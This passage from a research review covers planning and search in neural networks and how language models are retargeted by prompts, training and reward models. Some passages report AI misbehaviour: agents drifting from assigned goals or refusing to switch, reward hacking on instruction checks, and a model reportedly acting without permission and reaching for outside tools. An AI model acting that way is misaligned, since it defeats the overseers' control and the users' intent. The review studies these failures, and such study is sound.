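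The researchers broke activations down into features, patterns associated with particular concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. In the "rabbit" example, a similar change at any other point had no effect.

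The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the tools missed some of its plans. The model had two candidate rhymes active at once, but the experiments don't show that it worked out a line for each and compared them.

Changing features can also redirect the model where no planning seems to be involved. When Anthropic's researchers replaced features for "antonym" with features for "synonym", the model gave a synonym instead of an antonym in English, French and Chinese. Other work on such task vectors is about whole tasks specified in a prompt.

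In 2026, several papers extended the work on rhymes to other models. *What's the plan?* (2026) separates forward planning, in which the model represents a later word in advance, from backward planning, in which it chooses the words in between to lead to that word. It reports evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only forward planning in the Qwen-3 family. In the larger models (8 to 14 billion parameters), adding features for a new rhyme changed the line's ending. The researchers then kept the words a model had written before the new rhyme and let it finish the line without the added features. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so those words had not committed it to the new one. That figure is somewhat inflated because the test included only couplets that the model had originally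 rhymed correctly.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) warns against treating every rhyme that can be read from a model's activations as a plan. It counts a point in the text as an active planning site only if replacing the activations there with those from a different rhyme substantially redirects the output. The maze and Sokoban studies applied a similar standard by checking their probes with interventions.

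The plans also seem to be short. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed models that write out their reasoning and found that they plan only a little way ahead. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) had models generate random samples and found that information about future output fell sharply with distance. This information became much stronger as the models' own output accumulated, so part of what looks like a plan may form while the model is writing.

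### Comparing the systems

| System | Did its objective vary in training? | Did researchers find search? | Could they redirect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | No, but the levels did | Yes, from both ends of a route | To another route; no test of a new objective |
| Chess network | No, but the positions did | Look-ahead, with some evidence of alternatives | To riskier moves; no test of a new objective |
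| Maze agent | No, but the mazes did | Not tested | Partly, to other places |
| Craftax agent | No, but its subgoals did | No | Yes, to familiar subgoals, with retrained weights |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, writing rhymes | It learned to predict varied text | Planned words, but no test of search | Yes, to another rhyme in 70% of cases |

Five systems are too few, and differ in too many ways, to show what causes search. The Sokoban agent has one objective and searches, while the Craftax agent has many subgoals and relies on reflexes, but the number of goals may not explain the difference. The Sokoban agent runs the same layers repeatedly before each move, while the Craftax agent is a transformer. The games also differ, since a wrong push can ruin a Sokoban level, whereas the next step in Craftax is often obvious. Either the architecture or the game could explain the result. None of the game-playing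 agents trained on a series of changing final objectives.

The failure to find search in Craftax is also only weak evidence that the agent doesn't search. Bush used linear probes to test for a list of likely subgoals, so he could have missed a goal that wasn't on the list or that the network represented nonlinearly.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the Sokoban agent did not search by comparing several plans. They had found no representation of how good each plan was, and the benefit from extra thinking time did not match the amount of work A* needed on the same levels. A year later, they found evidence to the contrary in the same network, identifying competing routes and the weights used to choose between them.

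## Language models given new objectives by prompt

A language model is first trained on one objective, predicting the next piece of text. Developers then train it further to carry out tasks that people describe in words. A user can change the objective with every message without retraining the model.

### From predicting text to following instructions

A model trained only to predict text may respond to "Translate this sentence into French" with another translation exercise, because many exercise sheets continue that way. Users of early models had to write prompts whose most likely continuation was the answer, for example by ending them with "The French translation is".

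Instruction tuning trains a model on tasks phrased as requests, each with a good answer. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as instructions and used them to train FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters. They tested it on types of task left out of this training. Without worked examples, FLAN did better on 20 of 25 datasets than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and had no instruction tuning. The number of training datasets was one of the factors that mattered most, much as the number of training tasks mattered in the regression experiments.

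Many requests have no single right answer, so developers also train on human preferences. For InstructGPT, OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate responses that people had written. People then ranked several of the model's responses to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. A review by Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reports that people preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. The smaller model was better at doing what people asked, though it probably had less knowledge.

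### The instruction as an input

Let $c$ be an instruction, $x$ the material it applies to, and $D$ the collection of requests used in training. Instruction tuning and preference training both look for

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(c,x)\sim D}\big[\,J_c(\pi_\theta(x,c);\,x)\,\big],$$

where $J_c$ is how well the response carries out instruction $c$. This is Amos's formula for an amortized policy with one addition, since the policy $\pi_\theta$ now receives the objective as an input. After training, the weights $\theta^*$ stay fixed. A new instruction changes only the activations, so the model is a goal-conditioned policy whose goal can be any text.

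All instructions share the same training, so the break-even point doesn't depend on how often users switch tasks, as with the shared policy in the cost calculations. It can depend on how far a new instruction is from the ones in $D$. Language can express many more goals than a position on a map can, such as "go to the kitchen but stay off the carpet", but users can also write instructions that the trained policy carries out badly.

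An instruction might select among behaviors the model learned in training, such as summarizing, translating or writing a sonnet. Or it might set the target of a general problem-solving process, which then works out how to reach it. A model being easy to redirect doesn't show which of these is happening, since even a thermostat accepts a new temperature. A general process also doesn't have to be search, as the ridge regression example showed.

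### Activations that stand for a task

Researchers have found activations that seem to represent the task a model is doing. Suppose a model reads "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" and continues with "late". The examples indicate that the task is to give antonyms, although the word "antonym" never appears. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* traces information about the task to a small number of attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. The researchers averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task and added the averages to get what they called a function vector.

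To test it, they added the vector to the model's activations while the model read a new word in a different context, without examples or an instruction. With the antonym vector added, the model tended to give the new word's antonym. Task vectors come from a simpler procedure, in which a researcher copies the activations at the end of a list of examples into a run that has no examples. (The task vectors in forward-backward representations have a similar role, but the agent calculates those from rewards.)

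A fixed shift in a word's meaning can't explain how the vector makes the model produce antonyms, because turning "hot" into "cold" takes the opposite shift from turning "cold" into "hot". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) finds that part of a vector may act like such a shift, but that the rest is needed to make the model do the task. It concludes that the vectors are references to functions.

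That description suggests that the vector identifies a task and the model's weights contain the means of doing it. Consistent with this, adding the vector in a late layer has almost no effect, presumably because too few layers remain to carry out the task. For tasks like these, the evidence favors the view that the model selects among behaviors it has already learned. Anthropic's experiment, in which replacing "antonym" features with "synonym" features changed the answer, also supports this view.

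The tasks were short, though, and typically needed a one-word answer, and the models could already do them from examples. There may be no single vector that could be added to make a model plan a wedding for 80 people on a budget of €5,000, and a good plan would depend on many details of the request.

### Many instructions at once

Combining many ordinary instructions can make an objective less familiar, since the combination may be new even if each instruction is not. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* tested 20 models on writing a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When given 500 words, the best model included 68% of them.

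That result is out of date. In 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported that newer models included all 500 words, so Arize made longer lists from a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

| Model | Result on the longer lists |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% of words for lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very good up to 5,000, then often used its whole output on reasoning and wrote little or no report |
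| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half the words at 5,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began omitting words at about 750, and left out nearly half at 2,000 |

This blog post is from Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI agents. It is based on fairly few runs, with only 92 calls to GPT-5.5, and tests only whether a word appears.

Mixed instructions seem much harder. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva gave 14 models between one and 12 constraints, drawn from 30 kinds, and checked the results with a program. The models stopped performing reliably beyond five or six constraints. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so small error rates compound. A model with a 90% chance of meeting each of six constraints would meet all six only about 53% of the time.

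This also explains part of the difference from Arize's figures, which count the share of words included. A model that included each word with 99% probability would produce a complete list of 500 less than 1% of the time. Compliance with constraints on how parts of the text relate to each other fell 2.4 times as fast under load as compliance with constraints on single words. The constraints that failed first were not the ones that were hardest on their own.

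Scores also depend on whether a program or a language model checks the responses. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o followed single instructions 90% of the time on average, from 62% for an exact character count to 100% for avoiding commas. If errors were independent, it would follow ten average instructions together about 36% of the time. For ten instructions in that study, Kutomanov reports a success rate of 21% when a program checked the responses and 66% when another language model did. Tests that use a language model as the judge therefore need a separate check of its judgments.

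### Replacing instructions during a conversation

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested what happens when instructions change partway through a conversation. They simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, in which a user asks everyday questions and sets constraints on the answers, such as avoiding pronouns. They took the constraints from real conversations and removed those that models follow without being told. The answers were judged by a language model that was right about 94% of the time on test cases with known verdicts.

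| Constraints | Average fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50, 11 models | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, kept throughout | 26% | At most 12% |
| Three from the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | At most 12% |

In another set of conversations, the user replaced the constraint every five or ten turns, and each time average accuracy returned to its first-turn level. The models had more trouble keeping to an instruction than switching to a new one. They did best just after a change, which is when an agent with a stale policy does worst.

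So frequent changes did little harm here, at least when each new instruction was of a familiar kind and clearly replaced the old one. But accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had after the first turn, possibly because the model could still read the old instruction in the conversation. In an experiment by Wang and Sun that Kutomanov describes, models read a stream of updates to stored values and had to give the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of outdated updates, and text length alone didn't explain the fall.

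Reminders can help models follow instructions given earlier. In a 2024 test that scattered up to six requirements through a conversation about images, the share of requirements that models followed rose by an average of 22.3 percentage points when all of them were repeated at the end. This suggests that the models could often follow the instructions but did not find or use them when they appeared much earlier in the text.

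### Goal drift in long runs

An agent that works for hours may receive its objective once, then read a large amount of other text, including messages, tool results and a record of its own actions. Goal drift is a gradual departure from the assigned objective. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by putting four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), was either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Stocks that served one goal worked against the other. The agent then received emails and news articles with arguments for the opposite goal, but no orders to change.

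The drift score is the fall, under pressure, in the share of the budget that the agent invests in the right stocks. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximize profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding that this was the agent's only goal, and that it should completely ignore the other, reduced drift significantly in every case, so how well a prompt steers a model depends partly on its wording.

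Arike and colleagues also told agents to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then minimize emissions. After the switch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Agents were more likely to keep old stocks they should have sold than to buy more of the wrong kind.

Arike and colleagues ran two further tests to find the cause. When they replaced the profit phase with one long message of the same length, most agents drifted much less, so distance from the instruction was not the main problem. When they instead replaced the agent's own past responses with random strings, drift rose with the number of such responses, because agents tended to continue the pattern. Past actions in the text may therefore work like a habit, resembling a stale policy that comes from the conversation rather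 than the weights. They call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025. They all kept to the profit goal for 30 steps under pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

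Their goal reversal test is the closest to retargeting an agent. Each agent maximized profits for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimizing emissions, without sending a message about the change, and ran the agent for ten more steps. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profits, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it wrote out its reasoning first.

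Agents in this test almost always pursued one goal or the other perfectly, so those that failed to switch seem to have kept the wrong goal rather than lost the ability to pursue the new one. Results in the other tests were less clear. After a temporary goal ended, several models recognized that they should return to the main goal and invested new money to suit it, but failed to sell the old stocks.

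Failure to switch can also reflect uncertainty about which instruction counts. When the system prompt said to maximize profits and a user message said to minimize emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini models consistently followed the user, although they had switched readily when the system prompt changed. An agent that adopts every new goal it reads is easy to divert as well as easy to retarget, but the two GPT models were easy to retarget and hard to divert, so the two properties are compatible, at least in a simulation with only two goals and an obvious way to pursue each. In a second simulation, about ordering patients in an emergency room, most models recovered more easily from another agent's drift.

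In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model continued with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. These tests do not establish the cause, which OpenAI still plans to investigate, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

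### Instructions that conflict with habit

A rare or counterfactual request can sometimes show whether a model is selecting a learned behavior or working toward a target, because the two may give different answers. On a familiar request they give the same one. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base ten but 63 in base nine. Asked for the base-nine sum, a model that adds digits and carries in whatever base it is given will answer 63, while one that recalls stored base-ten sums will answer 62.

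*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests models on instructions that go against their training. Its 1,012 questions reverse conventions found in the examples that developers use for instruction tuning, such as giving correct answers and adding comments to code. The table gives scores out of 100 for some categories of the English questions.

| Model | All categories | Code without comments | Deliberately wrong answers | Instruction changed partway | Counterfactual answers |
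|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 75.7 | 82.9 | 78.9 | 84.6 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 73.7 | 83.7 | 75.3 | 78.4 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 82.9 | 30.8 | 56.2 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 49.2 | 75.6 | 57.4 | 60.5 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, standard | 30.4 | 76.4 | 14.3 | 39.5 | 45.7 |

These models are all from 2025. The two versions of Qwen3-30B are the most useful to compare because they are the same size. The thinking version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, did much better at deliberately giving wrong answers and at answering counterfactual questions, but no better at leaving out comments. It scored lower on question correction (11.1 against 27.0), so extra reasoning doesn't always help a model depart from its habits.

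A model may score low here even if it is capable of the task. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored zero on giving wrong answers to simple questions, which takes no special skill. Its training to answer correctly probably overrode the instruction. The chess network that found a sacrifice in an earlier layer and then played a quiet move failed in a similar way. Some trained habits may be worth keeping, since developers want models to be truthful. But for retargeting, the effect is the same as with a stale policy, because an objective from training determines the answer when the user has asked for something else.

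Sensitivity to wording also favors the idea that prompts select learned behaviors. Kutomanov describes a test by Dong and colleagues in which a model gets credit for a task only if it succeeds on every one of several versions, with changes such as a paraphrase or a distracting addition. Scores fell by up to 61.8%, and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model. If a model extracted the same target from every version, these changes should hardly matter. Part of the fall is unavoidable, though, because a model with a random 5% error rate would pass all versions of a four-version task only 81% of the time.

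Other results are hard to explain by stored responses alone. In Kutomanov's experiment, a model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules for replacing one word with another. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. The text and word pairs are randomly generated, so the model can't have stored the answers and has to apply the rules from the prompt. FLAN's success on types of tasks left out of its instruction tuning also suggests that it learned something more general than a list of responses.

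However, replacing words is a familiar operation, and the rules supply new content for it, just as a new metric supplies new numbers for a route planner's stored shortcuts. Both kinds of evidence fit a model that has learned many reusable operations, which a prompt can select, combine and fill with new details. Such a model could carry out a huge range of new objectives without a fully general problem solver. It would still fail when an objective needed an operation it had not learned, or when a strong habit interfered.

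To distinguish this possibility from a general process, researchers would need objectives that require an operation absent from the training data. That absence is hard to establish for models trained on much of the internet. Generating the task at random, as Kutomanov does, rules out memorized answers but not practice with similar tasks. None of these tests shows whether a model compares candidate answers before choosing one, so even clear success on a new objective would not be evidence of search.

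### Training a standing prompt into the weights

A prompt is easy to change, but the model has to process it with every request. If a company uses the same long prompt for months, it can train the prompt's effect into the model by context distillation. One copy of the model receives the prompt and answers many sample requests. A second copy, without the prompt, then trains to give the same answers. If $c$ is the prompt, $x$ a request, $y$ an answer and $\theta_0$ the original weights, the training minimizes

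$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(y \mid c, x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the second copy's probabilities are from the first's. For example, if the prompt says to answer in French, the second copy learns to answer in French without being told.

The break-even formula shows when this saves computation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt is 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word) and that a request and its answer total 500 tokens. Training uses 50,000 sample requests. For each one, the first copy processes 2,500 tokens and the second trains on 500, which takes about as much computation as processing 1,500. Training therefore takes about as much computation as processing 50,000 × (2,500 + 1,500) = 200 million tokens. Each later request saves 2,000 tokens, so distillation breaks even after 100,000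 requests.

Many services already store the processed form of a repeated prompt and reuse it. If this cuts the prompt's cost by 90%, distillation saves the equivalent of only 200 tokens per request and takes a million requests to break even. A company with 20,000 requests a week would need about a year to reach that number, and would never break even if it rewrote its prompt every month.

Distillation might also help a model keep to its instructions in long conversations, since the instructions would no longer be far back in the text. But it has the usual disadvantages of a stored policy. The second copy matches the first reliably only on requests like the samples, so it may ignore a rule that the samples seldom tested. When a rule changes, the company has to retrain from the original weights or add a prompt that contradicts the trained behavior, and *Inverse IFEval* suggests that models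 follow such prompts less reliably. So it makes sense to distill only instructions that are likely to last, such as a writing style, and to leave prices or current policies in the prompt.

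## Language models that search at run time or have the objective trained in

Developers can supply a standing prompt at run time or build it into a model's weights, and they have a similar choice with a reward model, the network that predicts which answers people will prefer. In best-of-n sampling, a simple form of runtime search, the language model writes n answers to each request and the system returns the one with the highest reward-model score. Reinforcement learning amortizes this search by using the same scores to train the language model until it writes high-scoring answers on the first attempt. Both methods can start from the same language model and reward model, so the comparison between them is closely matched.

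### Ranking answers or training on their scores

If developers replace the reward model, best-of-n sampling selects responses by the new objective from the next request, but a trained policy keeps reflecting the old objective until they retrain it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the system ranks 16 answers per request and that training takes as much computation as writing 1.5 million answers. The trained policy writes only one answer per request, saving 15, so the two methods use equal computation after 1,500,000/15, or 100,000, responses. If an objective lasts for 20,000 responses, ranking takes 320,000 generations, while training and then using the policy takes the equivalent of 1.52 million. If it lasts for a million responses, ranking takes 16 million and the trained policy takes 2.5 million. These figures exclude scoring the answers and making the new reward model that both methods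 need.

Best-of-n sampling can choose only among answers that the unchanged language model writes. If a new objective calls for a kind of answer that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 16 will include one only 1.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty at first, because it can reinforce only what the model produces, but each success makes that kind of answer more likely in later attempts.

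### Optimizing an imperfect reward too far

A reward model is an imperfect guide to what people want, so either method can raise the reward model's score while making the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on the labels. This let them optimize against a small reward model and check the results with the large one.

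Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy's answers and the original model's. The true score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, $d^2$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the true score would be 0.90 with 16 answers, peak at 1.00 with about 147, and fall to 0.66 with 60,000.

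Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the original than best-of-n sampling did before its true score peaked. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal reward-model scores, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked at a higher true score. Amortization therefore didn't lower the best quality available under this fixed objective. But over-optimization is easier to undo in best-of-n sampling, because developers can rank fewer answers, whereas with a trained policy they have to return to an earlier version. Training directly on preferences, without a reward model, doesn't avoid over-optimization either, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

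A new objective often comes with little data about what people prefer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model, $M$ comparisons between answers can improve the average answer by at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of answer quality, $K$ is the KL divergence from the original policy, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a request. If $p$ is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 41% when $K$ is large. Moving the policy further than the data supports gains nothing and risks over-optimization.

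In their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per request, the best true score grew much as this formula predicts. They got the same pattern from a mathematical stand-in for reinforcement learning, but did not train policies. The first comparisons help the most, which is useful to developers who change objectives often. Developers may still need a minimum number of comparisons, since the reward models in the 2022 experiments learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000.

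### Changing the mix of objectives during decoding

A system can also apply rewards while a language model is generating an answer. The model proposes several continuations, one or more reward models score them, and the system favors the highest-scoring ones before the next step. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) treats each part of this process as replaceable, so developers can change safety rules or the model's persona without retraining the model.

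A weighted sum of rewards can favor the objective to which the user gave less weight. Suppose a user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.2 and brevity a weight of 0.8. One continuation scores 9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for brevity, and another scores 3 and 0.9. The totals are 1.88 and 1.32, so the longer continuation is chosen, because the helpfulness scores vary over a wider range. *Swiss-Knife* identifies this problem in rewards from separately trained models, and also warns that decoding can collapse onto any pattern that a reward model overrates.

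Whether training or search works better may depend on the objective. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training improved mathematical accuracy only modestly, while guiding decoding with a model that scores partial solutions improved it much more. For more subjective objectives, such as helpfulness or engagement, training produced much of the improvement and guided decoding made smaller adjustments. Search seems to help most when the scoring model reliably distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

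### Whether long reasoning amounts to search

Reasoning models need no separate scorer at run time. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and reward correct answers. The model writes a long intermediate text before its answer. The trained model is a stored policy, but it uses a lot of computation on each problem.

Researchers who studied the Sokoban agent defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and selecting the best. A language model's intermediate text often resembles this process. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examined a solution by OpenAI's o1 and found that it often returned to earlier points and that its steps did not always follow from the ones before.

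In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) tested whether models answer correctly more often when they consider alternatives or correct themselves. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 small models and used GPT-4o to label these behaviors. Reasoning models considered alternatives in 22% to 52% of responses, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4% to 18% for ordinary models. But responses that considered alternatives were correct only one percentage point more often than those that didn't. The difference was larger for self-correction, at 12 points in text-only models.

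Models may consider alternatives mostly on hard problems, which could hide any benefit of doing so. To control for difficulty, the researchers had one reasoning model attempt each of 250 mathematics problems eight times. On the same problem, attempts that considered alternatives were correct about 5 percentage points more often, and attempts with self-correction about 27 points more often. On the MATH-500 benchmark, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of responses with a detected flaw, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. But ordinary models recovered from mistakes more often on a logic benchmark. These results are stronger evidence that reasoning models repair errors than that they choose among several plans.

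Some problems require branching. In the number game Countdown, a player might have to make 66 from 2, 3, 7 and 25. The solution is 25 × 3 − 7 − 2, but a player who starts with 25 + 7 may have to go back. If each pair of numbers allows four operations, there are 24 first steps and 1,152 complete calculations. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) trained models on written-out searches of this kind. The models learned to backtrack, but they also learned the inefficiencies of the searches they copied and could produce long reasoning that achieved little. A model that searches can therefore still search badly, because its way of searching is itself a stored policy.

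A model can also compare answers without writing anything. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied a model that reasons in its activations, and decoded which multiple-choice answer it favored at each step. The model first spread its probability over several answers and then settled on one, but in 32% of cases it switched, usually to the right answer. Making the wrong answers implausible shortened this exploration by 54%. However, the question supplied the candidate answers, so the experiment shows evaluation and selection more clearly than the generation of plans.

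### What extra computation can replace

Search has diminishing returns for language models, as it did for Braun's chess program. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve and the scorer is perfect, picking the best of 1,000 answers instead of the best of 16 takes more than 60 times the computation but gives less than twice the gain.

Long reasoning can let a small model outperform a larger one. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B solved 62.4% of a set of mathematics problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, about four times as large, solved 46.9%. The two models were also trained differently, so run-time computation accounts for only part of the difference. The benefit of longer reasoning also leveled off. When the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with limits of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens per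 response, its mathematics scores were 28.7%, 36.3%, 40.0% and 39.8%.

A cleaner comparison uses the same weights with reasoning on and off. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) did this on IFEval, a set of 541 requests with constraints that a program can check. In the Hunyuan family, the 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning scored 64.7%, slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter model without it. But the larger model gained nothing from reasoning, and all five Qwen3 models lost between 0.6 and 3.5 points with it, so extra computation did not reliably make up for smaller size on this task. Results were also uneven for newer models in *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests exact operations on characters. Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning when it had one example to follow, and Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on four tasks it had nearly mastered.

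### Following instructions after training for correct answers

Reasoning training also tests the claim that fixed objectives favor heuristics specific to one goal. Its reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct, yet it led models to deliberate more at run time, probably because the problems vary so much, as chess positions do. Whether this training also makes models harder to redirect is a separate question.

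Fu and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models on 420 mathematics problems with added instructions, such as to use no commas or to answer in Chinese. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions on 50.7% of problems. Size didn't guarantee obedience, since a 70-billion-parameter model scored 41.4% and Qwen3-4B scored 44.1%. The researchers also trained several models themselves. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

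| Training | Followed all instructions | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Copying long reasoning | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a small reward for format | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Performance on mathematics improved, but instruction following, already poor, generally got worse. However, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the format reward followed instructions slightly more often than before, 11.0% of the time, up from 10.0%.

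Fu and colleagues suggest that models trade off solving a problem against following its instructions. Part of their evidence is that models rarely do both in the same response, but low success on each would produce that pattern even without a trade-off. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32% of the problems and followed the instructions on 28%, so it would do both only 9% of the time if the two were unrelated. Better evidence is that a model followed fewer instructions when the researchers lengthened its reasoning by repeatedly making it continue when it was about to stop.

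Repeating the instructions at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's instruction-following score from 43.8% to 59.3%, much as reminders help in long conversations. But its mathematics score fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's mathematics score fell further, from 51.9% to 30.0%.

In separate experiments with a newer base model and different training data, obedience did not fall after mathematics training. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics and another on following instructions, then tested both copies on mathematics problems from Fu and colleagues' benchmark.

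| Model | Correct | Followed instructions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
| Trained on mathematics | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% |
| Trained on instructions | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% |

Each kind of training improved the skill it rewarded and left the other almost unchanged. Reasoning training may therefore leave obedience untrained more than it damages it.

The average can also hide changes in both directions. In Senthil Kumar's tests, turning reasoning on changed the result for 10% to 20% of Qwen3's requests. Reasoning raised scores by 5.3 points on constraints that involve counting or organizing the whole response, and lowered them by 8.5 points on constraints that require an exact form. The loss was only about 2 points when the answers compared were of similar length, so much of it came from changes in length. The same split appeared in the Hunyuan models, three of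 which improved overall. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) also reports cases of both kinds, based on a manual review of more than 1,500 examples. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports that instructions can interfere with problem solving in models without reasoning training as well.

Users have even less control over a model's reasoning. *ReasonIF* (2025) asked models to reason in a particular language, format or length, and every model complied less than 25% of the time.

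Several methods improve instruction following with little or no loss of mathematical ability. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) trains a model on reasoning that has been edited just enough to comply with the instructions, and reports that Qwen3-32B then followed instructions better and largely kept its ability on olympiad problems. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) combines the weights of a reasoning model with those of an instruction-tuned one. *ImpRIF* (2026) trains models to reason about complicated instructions, which improved both their instruction following and their mathematics.

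Rewarding a model for following instructions can teach it to meet the stated constraints with poor answers. For example, a program that checks for exactly three bullet points will accept three useless ones. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that published models trained with rewards from such checks satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. Adding a bonus based on how likely an answer is under a language model kept quality near or above its earlier level.

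### How one objective affects learning the next

Wei and colleagues also found that training for one objective can make the next one harder to learn. After mathematics training, Qwen3-8B-Base followed IFEval instructions 6.5 percentage points more often on average, but the share of requests with at least one success in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. Suppose a model succeeds on each of two requests 30% of the time. If training raises the first success rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero, the average rises to 40%, but the model will fail at the second request however many times it tries.

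This matters for retraining because reinforcement learning needs successes to reinforce. The method in these experiments compares several answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing when all are right or all are wrong. When the researchers began training the model trained on instructions to do mathematics, the share of problems with both right and wrong answers fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps, while about half of the problems still had no correct answers. The resources needed to build a new policy, $B$ in the break-even formula, can therefore depend on what the model learned before.

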